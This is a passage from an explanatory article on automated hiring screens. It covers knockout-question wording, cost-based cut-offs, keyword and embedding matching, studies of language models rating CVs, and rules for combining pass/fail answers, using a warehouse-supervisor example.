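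| Bottom 74% | 24.2 | 10.5 | $6,400 |

The last row shows the result if the company passed only people who were more likely than not to be capable. This would cost nearly twice as much as using the best cut-off. Even the best cut-off costs only slightly less than interviewing everyone, and the company would still have to pay for the test.

Years of experience are a weaker predictor, with a validity of 0.07. An applicant one standard deviation below the average for experience has a 37% chance of being capable, and an applicant one standard deviation above it has a 43% chance. Even someone with no experience would have well over a 20% chance, so at these costs the company has no reason to reject anyone for having too few years of experience.

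When 3,000 people apply for one post, losing a capable applicant costs the company very little, because many others remain. If that cost is $20, the threshold rises to 60/80, or 75%, and only about 44 of the 3,000 score high enough on the test. No amount of experience would bring anyone to 75%. This threshold is sensible given the company's own costs, but it excludes nearly all of the 1,200 people who could do the job. The calculation leaves out the cost of rejection to the applicant. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, so an employer could include it, but the formula doesn't require this.

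Employers can also get the costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan gives the example of a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. In the warehouse case, every rejection counts as zero. Measured from that starting point, passing a capable applicant gains $240 and passing anyone else loses $60.

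Few companies could confidently put a figure on any of this. eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* describes a simpler method. The employer starts from the score that matches the lowest acceptable performance, then considers whether outside factors, such as the pool of candidates, justify a higher one. This at least separates what the job needs from how many applications the employer has time to read. Cost models don't make that separation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observe that cost models for military enlistment find the most cost-effective cut-off but don't help to decide how much performance is enough.

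### Five faults of wording

A badly worded question can reject people who are well above any sensible cut-off. These are common faults, with a possible repair for each:

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names a credential instead of an ability | Do you have a project management certificate? | Have you planned a job that several people had to finish by a fixed date? |
| Names an industry | Do you have retail experience? | Have you served customers face to face, in any kind of work? |
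| Puts two conditions in one question | Have you managed staff and budgets? | Have you managed staff? Have you managed a budget? |
| Leaves out "equivalent" and "not sure" | Do you have a high school diploma? Yes / No | The same question, with "I have an equivalent" and "I'm not sure" as further answers |
| Leaves a term undefined | Are you proficient with spreadsheets? | Can you write a formula that adds up a column? |

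When a question names a credential or an industry, candidates who learned the same skill elsewhere have to answer "No". A hospital receptionist who has served the public for years, for example, would have to answer "No" to "Have you worked in retail?" A better question is about what the candidate has done, such as "Have you served the public?"

A question that joins two conditions with "and" rejects anyone who lacks either, and the stored answer doesn't show which one was missing. Joining them with "or" is usually harmless, because "a diploma or two years of similar work" gives people another way to say "Yes". Some evidence supports asking about conditions separately. In *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues (2022) found that women rated themselves higher on individual requirements than on the list as a whole.

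If a question uses undefined terms, each applicant has to guess the standard. Vague language is also common in job adverts. Nicks and colleagues reviewed 32 adverts and found that 78% asked for at least one of five soft skills, such as leadership or teamwork, and that most of those used broad phrases like "excellent communication skills". For their trial, they replaced "Good leadership skills" with a requirement to have managed "a team of at least two other people" or held a comparable leadership role. That would work quite well as a screening question. But making a requirement specific can easily add conditions to it. Their replacement for "Great communication skills" would not work well, because it requires regular contact with colleagues or customers as well as experience of presenting and of formal writing.

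An "equivalent" or "not sure" answer is only useful if a person reads what the applicant adds to it. Oracle's "to be verified" status, for example, would send such an application to a recruiter. If the software counts "not sure" as "No", applicants who honestly choose it will fail the question.

### Rewriting the warehouse questions

Three of the company's questions contain several of these faults. The degree question doesn't specify an accrediting body. The phrase "in logistics" excludes some people who ran a hospital store, and "supervised" could mean anything from hiring and firing to covering for an absent manager. The certificate question names a single product.

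| Original question | Replacement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a bachelor's degree from an accredited institution? | Have you written reports, at work or elsewhere, that other people had to act on? | Yes / No / Not sure |
| Have you supervised staff in logistics for at least five years? | How long have you directed other people's work, in any setting, including military service and unpaid work? | Never / Under 1 year / 1–3 years / Over 3 years / Not sure |
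| | How long have you been responsible for keeping stock records correct, in any kind of store or depot? | The same |
| Do you hold the named warehouse-software certificate? | What have you used to record stock? | The named program / Another program / Paper records / Nothing yet |

The company would reject candidates outright only if they answered "Never" to the question about directing people, because the new supervisor will be alone with a crew on the first night. It would read the other answers together or follow them up with a short test. The sergeant and the immigrant can now answer every question truthfully without harming their chances, and the carer, who had no trouble with the original three questions, is no worse off.

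An employer that must keep the degree question, perhaps because a client's contract requires it, could ask for "a bachelor's degree, or a qualification of the same level from any country". It could also add a "Not sure" answer with a box for the name of the qualification. An immigrant would no longer have to judge whether a foreign university counts.

The broader wording also admits weaker applicants, such as someone who led a group of volunteers for one summer and can truthfully choose "Under 1 year". With interviews at $60 and the costs in the worked case, the broader wording is still worth using.

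### Showing years instead of dates

The replacement questions ask how long people did the work, not when. In *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, Kristal, Nicks and colleagues (2023) tested a similar change on CVs. Between October 2019 and March 2020 they applied to 9,022 UK employers in eight sectors, including warehouse operations. Every application came from a fictitious Sarah Smith, a mother with nine years' experience in two jobs and qualifications slightly above what each post usually required. The researchers sent each employer one of four versions of the CV at random and counted callbacks, meaning invitations to the next stage or other clear signs of interest.

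| Version | How the CV showed Smith's work | Callback rate against the "years" version |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The number of years in each job, with no dates | – |
| No gap | Dates running up to the present | 2.9 percentage points lower |
| Unexplained gap | Dates ending two and a half years earlier | 4.9 points lower |
| Explained gap | The same dates, with a line about leaving to look after children | 5.0 points lower |

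According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, the "years" version received about 15% more callbacks than the versions with a gap and 8% more than the version without one. Explaining the gap, as job-search sites often recommend, worked no better than leaving it unexplained.

Kristal and colleagues then looked for the reason in online experiments. In one, 761 participants saw a CV from an applicant with ten years of experience. Those who saw the experience given in years remembered 9.4 years on average, while those who saw dates remembered 8.4. Those who saw years also rated the applicant about two points higher on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between male and female applicants. A further experiment found gains of similar size for applicants with five and with fifteen years of experience.

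The researchers acknowledge that the cover letters in the field experiment differed as well as the CVs, so the format of the CV may not explain the whole effect. The online experiments used no cover letter and still found small advantages for listing years instead of dates. All of these studies involved human readers. A filter that calculates gaps from dates might pass a CV without dates, or it might reject it as incomplete.

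The new format seems to work by drawing employers' attention to total experience, which is a weak predictor of performance. It removed a penalty that was even less justified than relying on total experience, but it probably didn't make employers better at judging ability.

### Who applies when the requirement is clear

Wording also affects who applies. *When to Apply?* (Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni, 2021) starts from the idea that people apply when they think their ability is above the bar, the level an employer will accept. They can misjudge their ability, the bar, or both. A vague requirement leaves them to guess the bar, and in the paper's experiments women tended to guess higher than men.

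The main test took place in 2017 on Upwork, a freelancing website. Coffman and colleagues contacted 1,083 freelancers whose profiles showed a score from one of the site's tests of management or analytical skill. Each could apply for an intermediate job paying $70 or an expert job paying $150. All read a general description of the expert job's requirements. One group read nothing more, a second also learned the score that most successful applicants would probably exceed, and a third read an explicit invitation to apply if they had that score.

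Among women who had the score, 6% applied for the expert job after reading the vague description and 29% after reading the invitation. Between 19% and 23% of men who had the score applied, whichever wording they read. Only describing the typical score had a weaker effect on qualified women, and that effect could have been due to chance. The invitation also lowered the application rate among people below the score by about 7 percentage points.

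Only about 100 of the women had the score, or some 33 for each wording, so the rise from 6% to 29% is roughly a rise from two women to ten. In a separate experiment with 1,502 online workers, a stated requirement narrowed the gap between men's and women's expectations of success but didn't significantly change who applied. Reviewers at three journals doubted whether the experiments fitted together. In *Explanation of Purpose of and Reporting Plans for Experiment* (2021), the team promised to repeat the Upwork design with new participants and to report the result whatever it was. The published paper, *Whether to Apply*, reports that clearer requirements raised applications from qualified women in a controlled setting and in the field, with mixed effects for men.

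Other experiments suggest a smaller difference between men and women. Nicks and colleagues showed 10,468 people one of three versions of a job advert to test the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet 100%. They found that the real figures were 52.1% for men and 55.7% for women. They could not tell whether specific wording narrows the gap, because participants didn't find the specific version any less ambiguous. *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified* (Salwender, 2024) reports that women wanted to feel better prepared than men did, but that this didn't reliably change their intention to apply. In *Words matter* (2024), Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein removed optional and superfluous qualifications from adverts for over 600 corporate jobs at Uber. Applications rose by 7%, with similar increases for men and women.

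A stated standard therefore seems likely to help some qualified people decide to apply, and there is little sign that it discourages them. How much it helps people with non-standard experience is less certain, since these experiments compared women with men. But the sergeant also has to guess whether military supply experience counts when an advert asks for "a strong logistics background" and doesn't mention it.

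### Generous and cautious answers

Applicants also have to guess which experience counts toward the cut-off in a knockout question, and the software doesn't check their answers. Suppose two people each ran a crew for four years and stood in for an absent supervisor for another eighteen months. When asked whether they have five years of supervising experience, one counts the eighteen months and clicks "Yes", while the other leaves them out and clicks "No". The software rejects only the second applicant, though both answered honestly.

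If 20 of the 100 warehouse applicants could honestly answer either way and half of them read the question generously, ten pass and ten fail despite having much the same experience. The question has then sorted those 20 by confidence, and may have sorted them partly by sex. In the trial by Nicks and colleagues, less qualified men rated their fit with the job higher than similarly qualified women did, although the difference disappeared among the better qualified. Murciano-Goroff (2020), cited by Coffman and colleagues, found that female software engineers were less likely than equally skilled men to list a skill on their CVs. Both findings are indirect evidence, because the first comes from a hypothetical job and the second from CVs, where an unlisted skill doesn't bring automatic rejection.

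Some applicants lie, and they can use a clear requirement to work out what to claim. If an advert requires five years of experience and applicants type in their own number, someone with four years has a reason to enter five. Coffman and colleagues could publish their standard safely because Upwork had calculated the scores, so freelancers couldn't enter better ones. Hiding the cut-off makes this kind of lying harder, but brings back the guesswork that seems to have kept qualified women from applying on Upwork.

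The company can avoid some of this by stating the requirement and asking for facts on the form. "Where did you last direct a crew, and how many people were in it?" is harder to answer with an exaggeration than "Do you have supervisory experience?", because the applicant would have to invent a workplace. A recruiter can also check the answer with a phone call. For stock control, the company can give a short test instead of relying on applicants' opinions of their own skill.

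Any check of the answers should include some "No" answers. Tennessee's recruiters review only the "Yes" answers, which catches applicants who exaggerate but misses those who undersell themselves. The "Not sure" option also needs care, because if applicants suspect that it leads to a slower decision or a quiet rejection, the confident ones will click "Yes" instead and only the cautious will still choose it.

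## Reading the answer from a CV: keyword matching and language models

An employer can also use software to answer the questions from the CV, so that applicants no longer have to guess what counts as supervising. The software then has to match the wording of the CV to the wording of the requirement. People with unusual experience often describe it in unusual words, so the result depends heavily on whether the software compares words or meanings.

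### Matching words

Keyword matching starts from a list of required terms, which the employer writes or the software extracts from the job description. The software splits the CV into words, counts how many of the listed terms appear, and passes the applicant if the count reaches a set minimum.

Suppose the warehouse company lists the keywords "logistics", "warehouse", "inventory", "supervisor" and "scheduling", and requires at least two. The sergeant's CV reads "Led 14 soldiers running a supply depot, accountable for all materiel and the duty roster". That line covers all five in army language but contains none of the keywords, so the sergeant fails. An applicant who has never supervised anyone but wrote "Helped the warehouse supervisor count inventory" matches three keywords and passes.

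A keyword rule can only record a term as found or not found, so experience described in different words gets the same result as no experience. *AI Hiring with LLMs*, a 2025 paper on CV screening, mentions older programs that failed to treat "software developer" as equivalent to "software engineer". An employer can add synonyms to the keyword list, but only for the careers it has thought of.

Keyword matching is cheap, gives the same result every time, and works well when everyone uses the same words for something, such as the name of a licence. An employer can also tell a rejected applicant exactly which term was missing.

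### Matching meanings

Other software compares texts by meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "Supply depot" and "warehouse" should therefore end up close together. The software measures the closeness of the CV's vector v and the job description's vector w by their cosine similarity:

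s = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CVs that score above a cut-off pass the screen.

Fofanah (2026), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*, compared keyword matching with matching by similarity of meaning on 1,000 synthetic pairs of a CV and a job description. The wording of the CVs varied through synonyms, spelled-out acronyms, different job titles and reordered descriptions, but the skills stayed the same. Keyword matching rejected 55% of the qualified pairs, while matching by meaning rejected 8%. Among the pairs that matching by meaning passed, 89% were qualified, compared with 62% for keyword matching.

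Fofanah tested no commercial system, so these are not error rates for real hiring software. Fofanah also built the data to vary in wording, which keyword matching handles badly. The cut-offs seem to have favoured similarity too. They were set to give comparable acceptance rates, but the published results imply that similarity passed about 40% more CVs, which would by itself reduce wrongful rejections.

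A second simulation was less favourable to similarity. In *The Algorithmic Barrier*, Fofanah (2026) drew each job's requirements from a list of 35 skills and counted candidates as qualified if they had at least 80% of the skills their job required. The program then chose the wording for each skill at random. The counts of unqualified candidates below are calculated from the published percentages.

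| | Keyword matching | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates rejected, out of 500 | 239 | 51 |
| Unqualified candidates passed, out of 500 | about 30 | about 290 |

Similarity matching passed nearly 190 more qualified people than keyword matching did, but also about 260 more unqualified ones. A stricter cut-off didn't help. When Fofanah raised it until 81% of the people who passed were qualified, similarity matching rejected 74% of the qualified candidates. Keyword matching rejected a smaller share of the qualified candidates, and a larger share of the people it passed were qualified.

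At the warehouse company's earlier costs of $60 for a wrongful pass and $240 for a wrongful rejection, keyword matching's errors would cost about $59,000 and similarity's about $29,000. Interviewing all 1,000 people would waste $30,000, only slightly more than similarity would. If a wrongful rejection cost just $20, as in the example with 3,000 applicants, keyword matching would be much cheaper than similarity, but it would still reject nearly half of the qualified people.

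The result also depends on how unusual the wording is. Fofanah used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error. When candidates mostly used standard terms, keyword matching scored 0.92 and similarity 0.73. When the wording varied most, keyword matching fell to 0.28 and similarity only to 0.69. Fofanah acknowledges that the direction of the result was predictable from the design of the data, and that the keyword rule does not represent any vendor's product. Nobody knows how much the wording of real CVs varies, or how much further a veteran's CV departs from the standard terms than a warehouse manager's does.

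### Three ways to ask a language model

A language model can read the whole CV and answer a question about it. The employer can ask it whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) put this question to fourteen models, telling each to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no".

A screen can also use a language model to score candidates. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated applicants for an operations manager's post at a logistics company, each giving a single number from 0 ("definitely do not advance") to 100 ("definitely advance").

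The third option is to list the requirements and have the model label the evidence for each one as present, absent or unclear. Ashby's review tool works in much the same way. For the sergeant, the three forms might produce these replies:

| Form | Question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Should this applicant go on to an interview? | No |
| Score | How suitable is this applicant, from 0 to 100? | 61 |
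| Labels | Does the CV show that the applicant meets each requirement? | Directing a crew: present. Stock control: unclear. Written English: present. |

A recruiter who gets only the verdict can't tell what went wrong. With the labels, the recruiter can see that the doubt is about stock control and could settle it by asking the sergeant a short question.

### Six forms of judgement on the same CVs

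In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested these three forms and three others. They collected 14 job descriptions from India in information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. For each job, a language model wrote a baseline CV that showed the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The baseline for a backend software engineer, who writes the parts of a program that run on a server, had three years of programming and three required skills: building interfaces between programs, working with databases, and automated testing.

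Roy and colleagues then made 14 more versions of each CV. Seven lacked one, two or all three of the chosen required qualifications, and seven added one, two or three preferred ones, for a total of 210 CVs. When 15 experts compared the edited CVs with the baselines, about 80% of their judgements matched the intended ranking, so it was not always obvious to people either.

Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each CV 20 times to allow for variation between answers. The judgements took six forms: a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, labels for each qualification, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgement became less favourable after the researchers removed required qualifications.

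| Model | Verdict, one removed | Verdict, three removed | Grade, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

For the software engineer, MiniMax shortlisted every version of the CV every time, although its mean score was 72.0 for the baseline, 59.5 for the version without the three required skills, and 81.2 for the version with three preferred skills added.

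The pass/fail verdicts in this experiment were too insensitive, often letting through CVs that lacked what the employer had asked for. A knockout question has the opposite problem, because it rejects people who, like the sergeant, can do the work. These results are therefore not evidence that yes/no verdicts from language models reject too many people.

Some of the difference between scores and verdicts comes from how Roy and colleagues counted responses. They included any fall in the average score, however small, and scores could move along a hundred-point scale. The models may also have had some reason to be lenient. If an employer doesn't specify whether a missing requirement means rejection, how much the requirement counts depends on the model's interpretation.

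### Setting a cut-off on a model's score

The same missing skill lowered the score much more with some models than with others. For a mid-level software engineer, Roy and colleagues estimated that losing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 4 points with DeepSeek and Nemotron, 8 with MiniMax and 20 with GPT-OSS. Losing the evidence of automated testing slightly raised the estimated score with DeepSeek and Nemotron.

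An employer therefore can't simply reuse one model's cut-off with another. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off that best reproduced its own verdicts: 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer that used DeepSeek's 73 with MiniMax would reject the baseline engineer, who has every required skill and scored 72.0. But MiniMax's own cut-off of 53 would pass the version of the engineer who lacks three required skills and scored 59.5. For this job and this model, a cut-off in the mid-60s would separate the two.

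An employer can find such a cut-off by running the model on CVs for which it already knows the right result. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies for each type of job. Matching the model's own verdicts is a poor goal if those verdicts barely change when a CV lacks a requirement. A pilot that uses only conventional CVs could still produce a cut-off that rejects unconventional ones.

### Labels and comparisons

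Labels avoid the cut-off problem, but they have to be right. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that Roy and colleagues had added. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the detection rate ranged from 26% with MiniMax to 87% with DeepSeek. A recruiter relying on MiniMax's labels would not find out about most of the missing qualifications.

When a model compared two CVs, it chose the stronger one more often if that CV appeared second. With DeepSeek and Nemotron, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it appeared first. In groups of four, the stronger CV did best when it appeared last. An employer would have to run each comparison in several orders to even out the effect of position.

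Roy and colleagues adapted their method from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), in which Castleman, Shen and colleagues asked nine models to pick the better-qualified of two candidates or abstain. When the CVs differed by one qualification, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right about 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B was right at most half the time. When they differed by three, most of the models were right at least 95% of the time.

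For eight of the nine models, most errors were abstentions. An abstention does an applicant little harm if a person then reviews the case, but a system that treats it as a "No" would reject the applicant. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real CVs from an online forum. Larger and newer models generally did better, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well make fewer of these errors.

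The two experiments show whether a model responds when database skills are removed from a CV, but not whether it recognises those skills under another name, because neither experiment replaced a qualification with an equivalent one. A simple keyword filter could detect deleted skills very well and still reject the sergeant.

### The same facts in a different form

People with the same experience also present it differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five forms. One was a plain list, and the others added repetition, turned the list into paragraphs, polished the prose, or imitated the damage software can cause when extracting text from a file. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts.

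The models scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs. A change of form altered 29% to 46% of outcomes, depending on the model. The most accurate model, which gave the stronger candidate the higher score 78% of the time, still changed 30% of its decisions. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, so the figures measure instability rather than error.

These were small open models, including an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models now available. Two word-matching methods changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions. But the new versions of the CVs were deliberately written to keep many of the phrases those methods search for, so the test left out much of the variation in vocabulary that causes most of their errors.

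Cover letters raise a similar problem. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write letters for the same candidates and nine of those models score them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models were given only the letter, the choice of writing model moved the average score by up to about half a point in either direction. When they were also given the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost out because of the model that wrote their letter. Letters from the small models that people can run free on a laptop scored lowest, which puts applicants who can't pay for a better model at a disadvantage.

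Pagan and colleagues sorted candidates into stronger and weaker groups by how closely their CVs resembled the job description. By that measure, a sergeant who wrote in army terms could have counted as a weaker candidate from the start. The study is good evidence about the effect of writing style, but it can't show whether the models underrate people who describe relevant work in unfamiliar language.

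### Recognising equivalent experience

Few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, directly test whether language models recognise military, foreign, self-taught or interrupted experience. A researcher could run a simple test by describing the same job once in an army depot and once in a civilian warehouse, then comparing the model's answers.

The closest evidence concerns freelance programmers. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), working at the freelance marketplace Malt, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt was using. They combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate the chance of hiring on a 10-point scale. Every project required specific programming tools and at least five years of experience.

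| Difference from a well-matched profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Tools that are a close substitute | −0.3 |
| Tools that are a distant substitute | −0.7 |
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| No work history on the marketplace | −1.2 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

The model gave substantial credit for related skills, which a keyword rule would have missed unless the employer had listed them. But those skills were in well-known programming tools, and a model's training text probably links such tools to each other far more often than it links an army supply post to a civilian warehouse.

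The penalty for short experience is a worse sign for career changers. The model took off 2.25 points for falling four years short and added almost nothing for four extra years, so it worked much like a five-year cut-off. Years of experience before hire hardly predict performance, yet falling short on them lowered the score more than anything else in the table. Newcomers to the marketplace also lost 1.2 points for having no record there, whatever they had done elsewhere.

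Chupilkin compared how 18 language models rated applicants with and without degrees. Every applicant had eight years of directly relevant operations experience, had managed 15 people, met every essential skill in the job description and had a strong performance record. A degree still raised the score by 2.13 points on average, and every model rated graduates higher. Ratings also differed by race and sex. The average score was almost 95, so two points would rarely matter with a lenient cut-off but could easily decide who comes first in a ranking. An employer that has deleted its degree question could therefore reintroduce a small preference for degrees by using a model to rate applicants.

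*BiasLab* (2026) tested how far ten models agreed with the statement that a candidate with an employment gap "performs as well on the job" as one without, and with its opposite. All ten leaned towards the candidates with gaps. That is mildly encouraging for the carer, but agreeing with a general statement is different from scoring a CV with three missing years. *BiasLab* also notes that no known published study has established whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired.

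Research on veterans is even less direct. *WarBias* (2026), a collection of stereotypes for testing language models, includes the claim that veterans "cannot apply their military skills in civilian work". It can test whether a model repeats that prejudice, but not whether the model connects "materiel" with "inventory", as the sergeant needs it to.

An employer can help with that connection by having the model check the CV against a broader requirement than "logistics experience", such as the warehouse company's new question about stock records. If the model labels the requirement "unclear" or "absent", the company can ask the sergeant directly, which takes far less effort than an interview and lets the sergeant explain what a supply depot does.

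## Combining the answers into a decision

The software has to combine the answers into a single decision, whether they come from a form or a CV. The same answers can lead to an interview under one rule and a rejection under another.

### Four rules for one form

The warehouse company's form uses an all-must-pass rule, which rejects anyone who fails any one question. A points rule adds up the answers, so strength on one question can make up for weakness on another. If every question carries the same weight, the points rule becomes "at least m of k", for example at least five right answers out of six. Textbooks such as eCampusOntario's *10.5 Common Decision-Making Models* call points rules compensatory, and call rules "multiple cutoff" or "multiple hurdle" when nothing can make up for a failure.

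The company could also use a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions in a fixed order, each of which can end the process. An all-must-pass rule is a tree in which every early exit is a rejection. In other trees, some early exits lead to an interview instead. For the warehouse post, the company might reject anyone who has no right to work or can't work nights, interview everyone else who has supervised for five years, and ask only the remaining candidates about the certificate.

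Suppose the points rule gives three points for supervising and one for each of the other right answers, and passes anyone with at least six of the eight points. The table shows the results of all four rules for our three applicants and for someone who meets every requirement except the right to work.

| Rule | Sergeant | Carer | Immigrant | No right to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
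| At least five of six | Rejected | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Points | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Short tree | Passed | Passed | Passed | Rejected |

The sergeant lacks both the degree and the certificate, so a rule that allows one miss still rejects the sergeant. The points rule passes the sergeant because supervising earns the most points, but it also passes someone the company can't legally employ. The tree classifies all four candidates correctly, but only because of its questions and their order. A tree that started by rejecting everyone who answered "No" to the degree question would reject both the sergeant and the immigrant.

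### How small differences compound

Suppose the six questions are independent, so that failing one makes an applicant no more or less likely to fail another. A qualified applicant from the usual route passes each question with probability 0.98, and a qualified applicant with non-standard experience passes each with probability 0.90. If applicants must pass all six, these probabilities multiply, so the screen passes 0.98⁶, or 89%, of the qualified standard applicants but only 0.90⁶, or 53%, of the qualified non-standard ones.

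| Questions | Qualified standard applicants passed | Qualified non-standard applicants passed | Ratio | Impact ratio if each question has 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 92% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 89% | 53% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The last column is a separate calculation for a legally protected group. It compares selection rates for all applicants, qualified or not, and assumes an impact ratio of 0.95 on every question. Each question is well above the four-fifths line, but the screen as a whole falls below it at the fifth question, so an employer that checked the questions only one at a time would miss the problem.

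Hiring in stages has the same problem. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that a process can be unfair even when every stage is approximately fair, meaning that qualified people from each group have nearly equal chances of passing it. The paper also identifies circumstances in which fair stages do guarantee a fair process. An employer therefore can't assume either result and has to measure the outcome of the whole screen.

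### Allowing one miss

If an applicant passes each question with probability p, the chance of passing at least five out of six is

p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p)

The formula gives a pass rate of 99% for qualified standard applicants and 89% for qualified non-standard ones. The ratio of the non-standard rate to the standard rate rises from 0.60 to 0.89, but more unqualified applicants also pass. If they pass each question with probability 0.6, the share who pass the whole screen rises from 5% to 23%.

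Whether this is worth it depends on the costs. Of the 100 warehouse applicants, 40 could do the job, and we assume that 20 of those have standard experience and 20 have non-standard experience. As before, a wrongful rejection costs the company $240 and a wrongful pass costs $60.

| Right answers required | Capable standard applicants passed, out of 20 | Capable non-standard applicants passed, out of 20 | Others passed, out of 60 | Cost of the errors |
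|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 17.7 | 10.6 | 2.8 | $3,000 |
| At least five | 19.9 | 17.7 | 14.0 | $1,400 |
| At least four | 20.0 | 19.7 | 32.7 | $2,000 |

Allowing one miss costs the company less than half as much as allowing none. If a wrongful rejection cost only $20, as in the example with 3,000 applicants, the all-must-pass rule would be cheaper. Its errors would cost about $400 for every 100 applicants, compared with $900 if one miss were allowed. A company with far too many applications therefore has a financial reason to keep the all-must-pass rule, even though it rejects 47% of the capable people with non-standard experience.

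The six questions in this example are also much more predictive than most real ones. Each correlates at about 0.38 with being able to do the job, while education level correlates at about 0.10 with performance. No combining rule could get results like these from questions about degrees and employment gaps.

Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006), in *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests in personnel selection*, use a result from economics showing that the best way to combine independent pass/fail tests is to require a minimum number of passes. That number depends on the quality of the tests, the share of suitable applicants and the value of each kind of correct decision. It also depends on how strict each test is, so they choose the cut-offs and the number of passes together.

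In one example, a large company rated 127 candidates for trainee posts on 15 exercises, each out of 100. The company considered a correct pass twice as valuable as a correct rejection. The best rule was to require nine passes out of 15, with a cut-off of about 60 on the leadership exercise. The best leadership cut-off fell to 51 when 13 passes were required and rose to 73 when only three were required.

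An employer therefore makes the whole form too strict if it sets each of six knockout questions as strictly as it would set a single one. If it requires candidates to pass every question, it should ask for less on each, perhaps one year of supervising instead of five. The trainee example is better evidence for lowering the requirements than for the exact numbers, because Ben-Yashar and colleagues optimised the rule for the leadership exercise alone and had to use rejected candidates' scores to estimate how they would have performed.

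### When one person fails several questions

Real answers are rarely independent. The sergeant's missing degree and missing certificate have the same cause, nine years of running an army depot. If failures cluster like this, the same number of failures is spread over fewer people, so an all-must-pass rule rejects fewer applicants in total.

In the table, every question still recognises 90% of qualified non-standard applicants. Only the overlap between the failures changes.

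| How the failures overlap | Pass all six | Pass at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fails more than one question | 40% | 100% |
| Failures are independent | 53% | 89% |
| One applicant in five passes each question with probability 0.58, the others with 0.98 | 72% | 84% |
| The same 10% fail every question | 90% | 90% |

The 53% figure therefore overstates the damage when failures cluster and understates it when different people fail each question. Clustering also makes a free miss less useful. In the last row it helps nobody, because everyone the screen rejects has failed every question. An employer with many applicants like the sergeant would do better to reword or remove the questions they fail than to change the rule.

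*Reproducing canonical examples from the literature*, published on CRAN, the software archive for the statistical language R, simulates applicants who face four modestly correlated hurdles. Cut-offs that would pass 10%, 20% and 40% of applicants if the hurdles were independent pass 16%, 27% and 46% instead, so the correlations weaken the compounding but most of it remains.

### Points or hurdles

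CRAN's simulation follows Ock and Oswald (2018), who compared points rules with hurdles in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*. They concluded that points rules are generally more reliable, but that employers may prefer hurdles because giving every test to every applicant takes time and money.

The simulation uses four measures: a test of mental ability, an interview, and tests of conscientiousness and integrity. The top 10% of applicants by weighted points had an expected performance 1.05 standard deviations above the average applicant's. For applicants who passed hurdles meant to select about the same share, the figure was 0.75. Part of this gap arises because the hurdles actually passed 16% of applicants and so were less selective. Using the same figures, the top 16% by points would be about 0.90 standard deviations above average, so roughly half of the advantage remains when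 both methods select the same share.

Hurdles can still be the better choice if they save enough money. An employer that gives a cheap test first and interviews only those who pass it avoids hundreds of interviews. Hurdles don't offer this saving within a single form, because the applicant has already answered all six questions and the software can add up the answers as easily as it can stop at the first wrong one.

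### What a simple rule gives up

All the rules so far are simple in that they group people with different abilities together and treat them alike. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that this harms disadvantaged groups.

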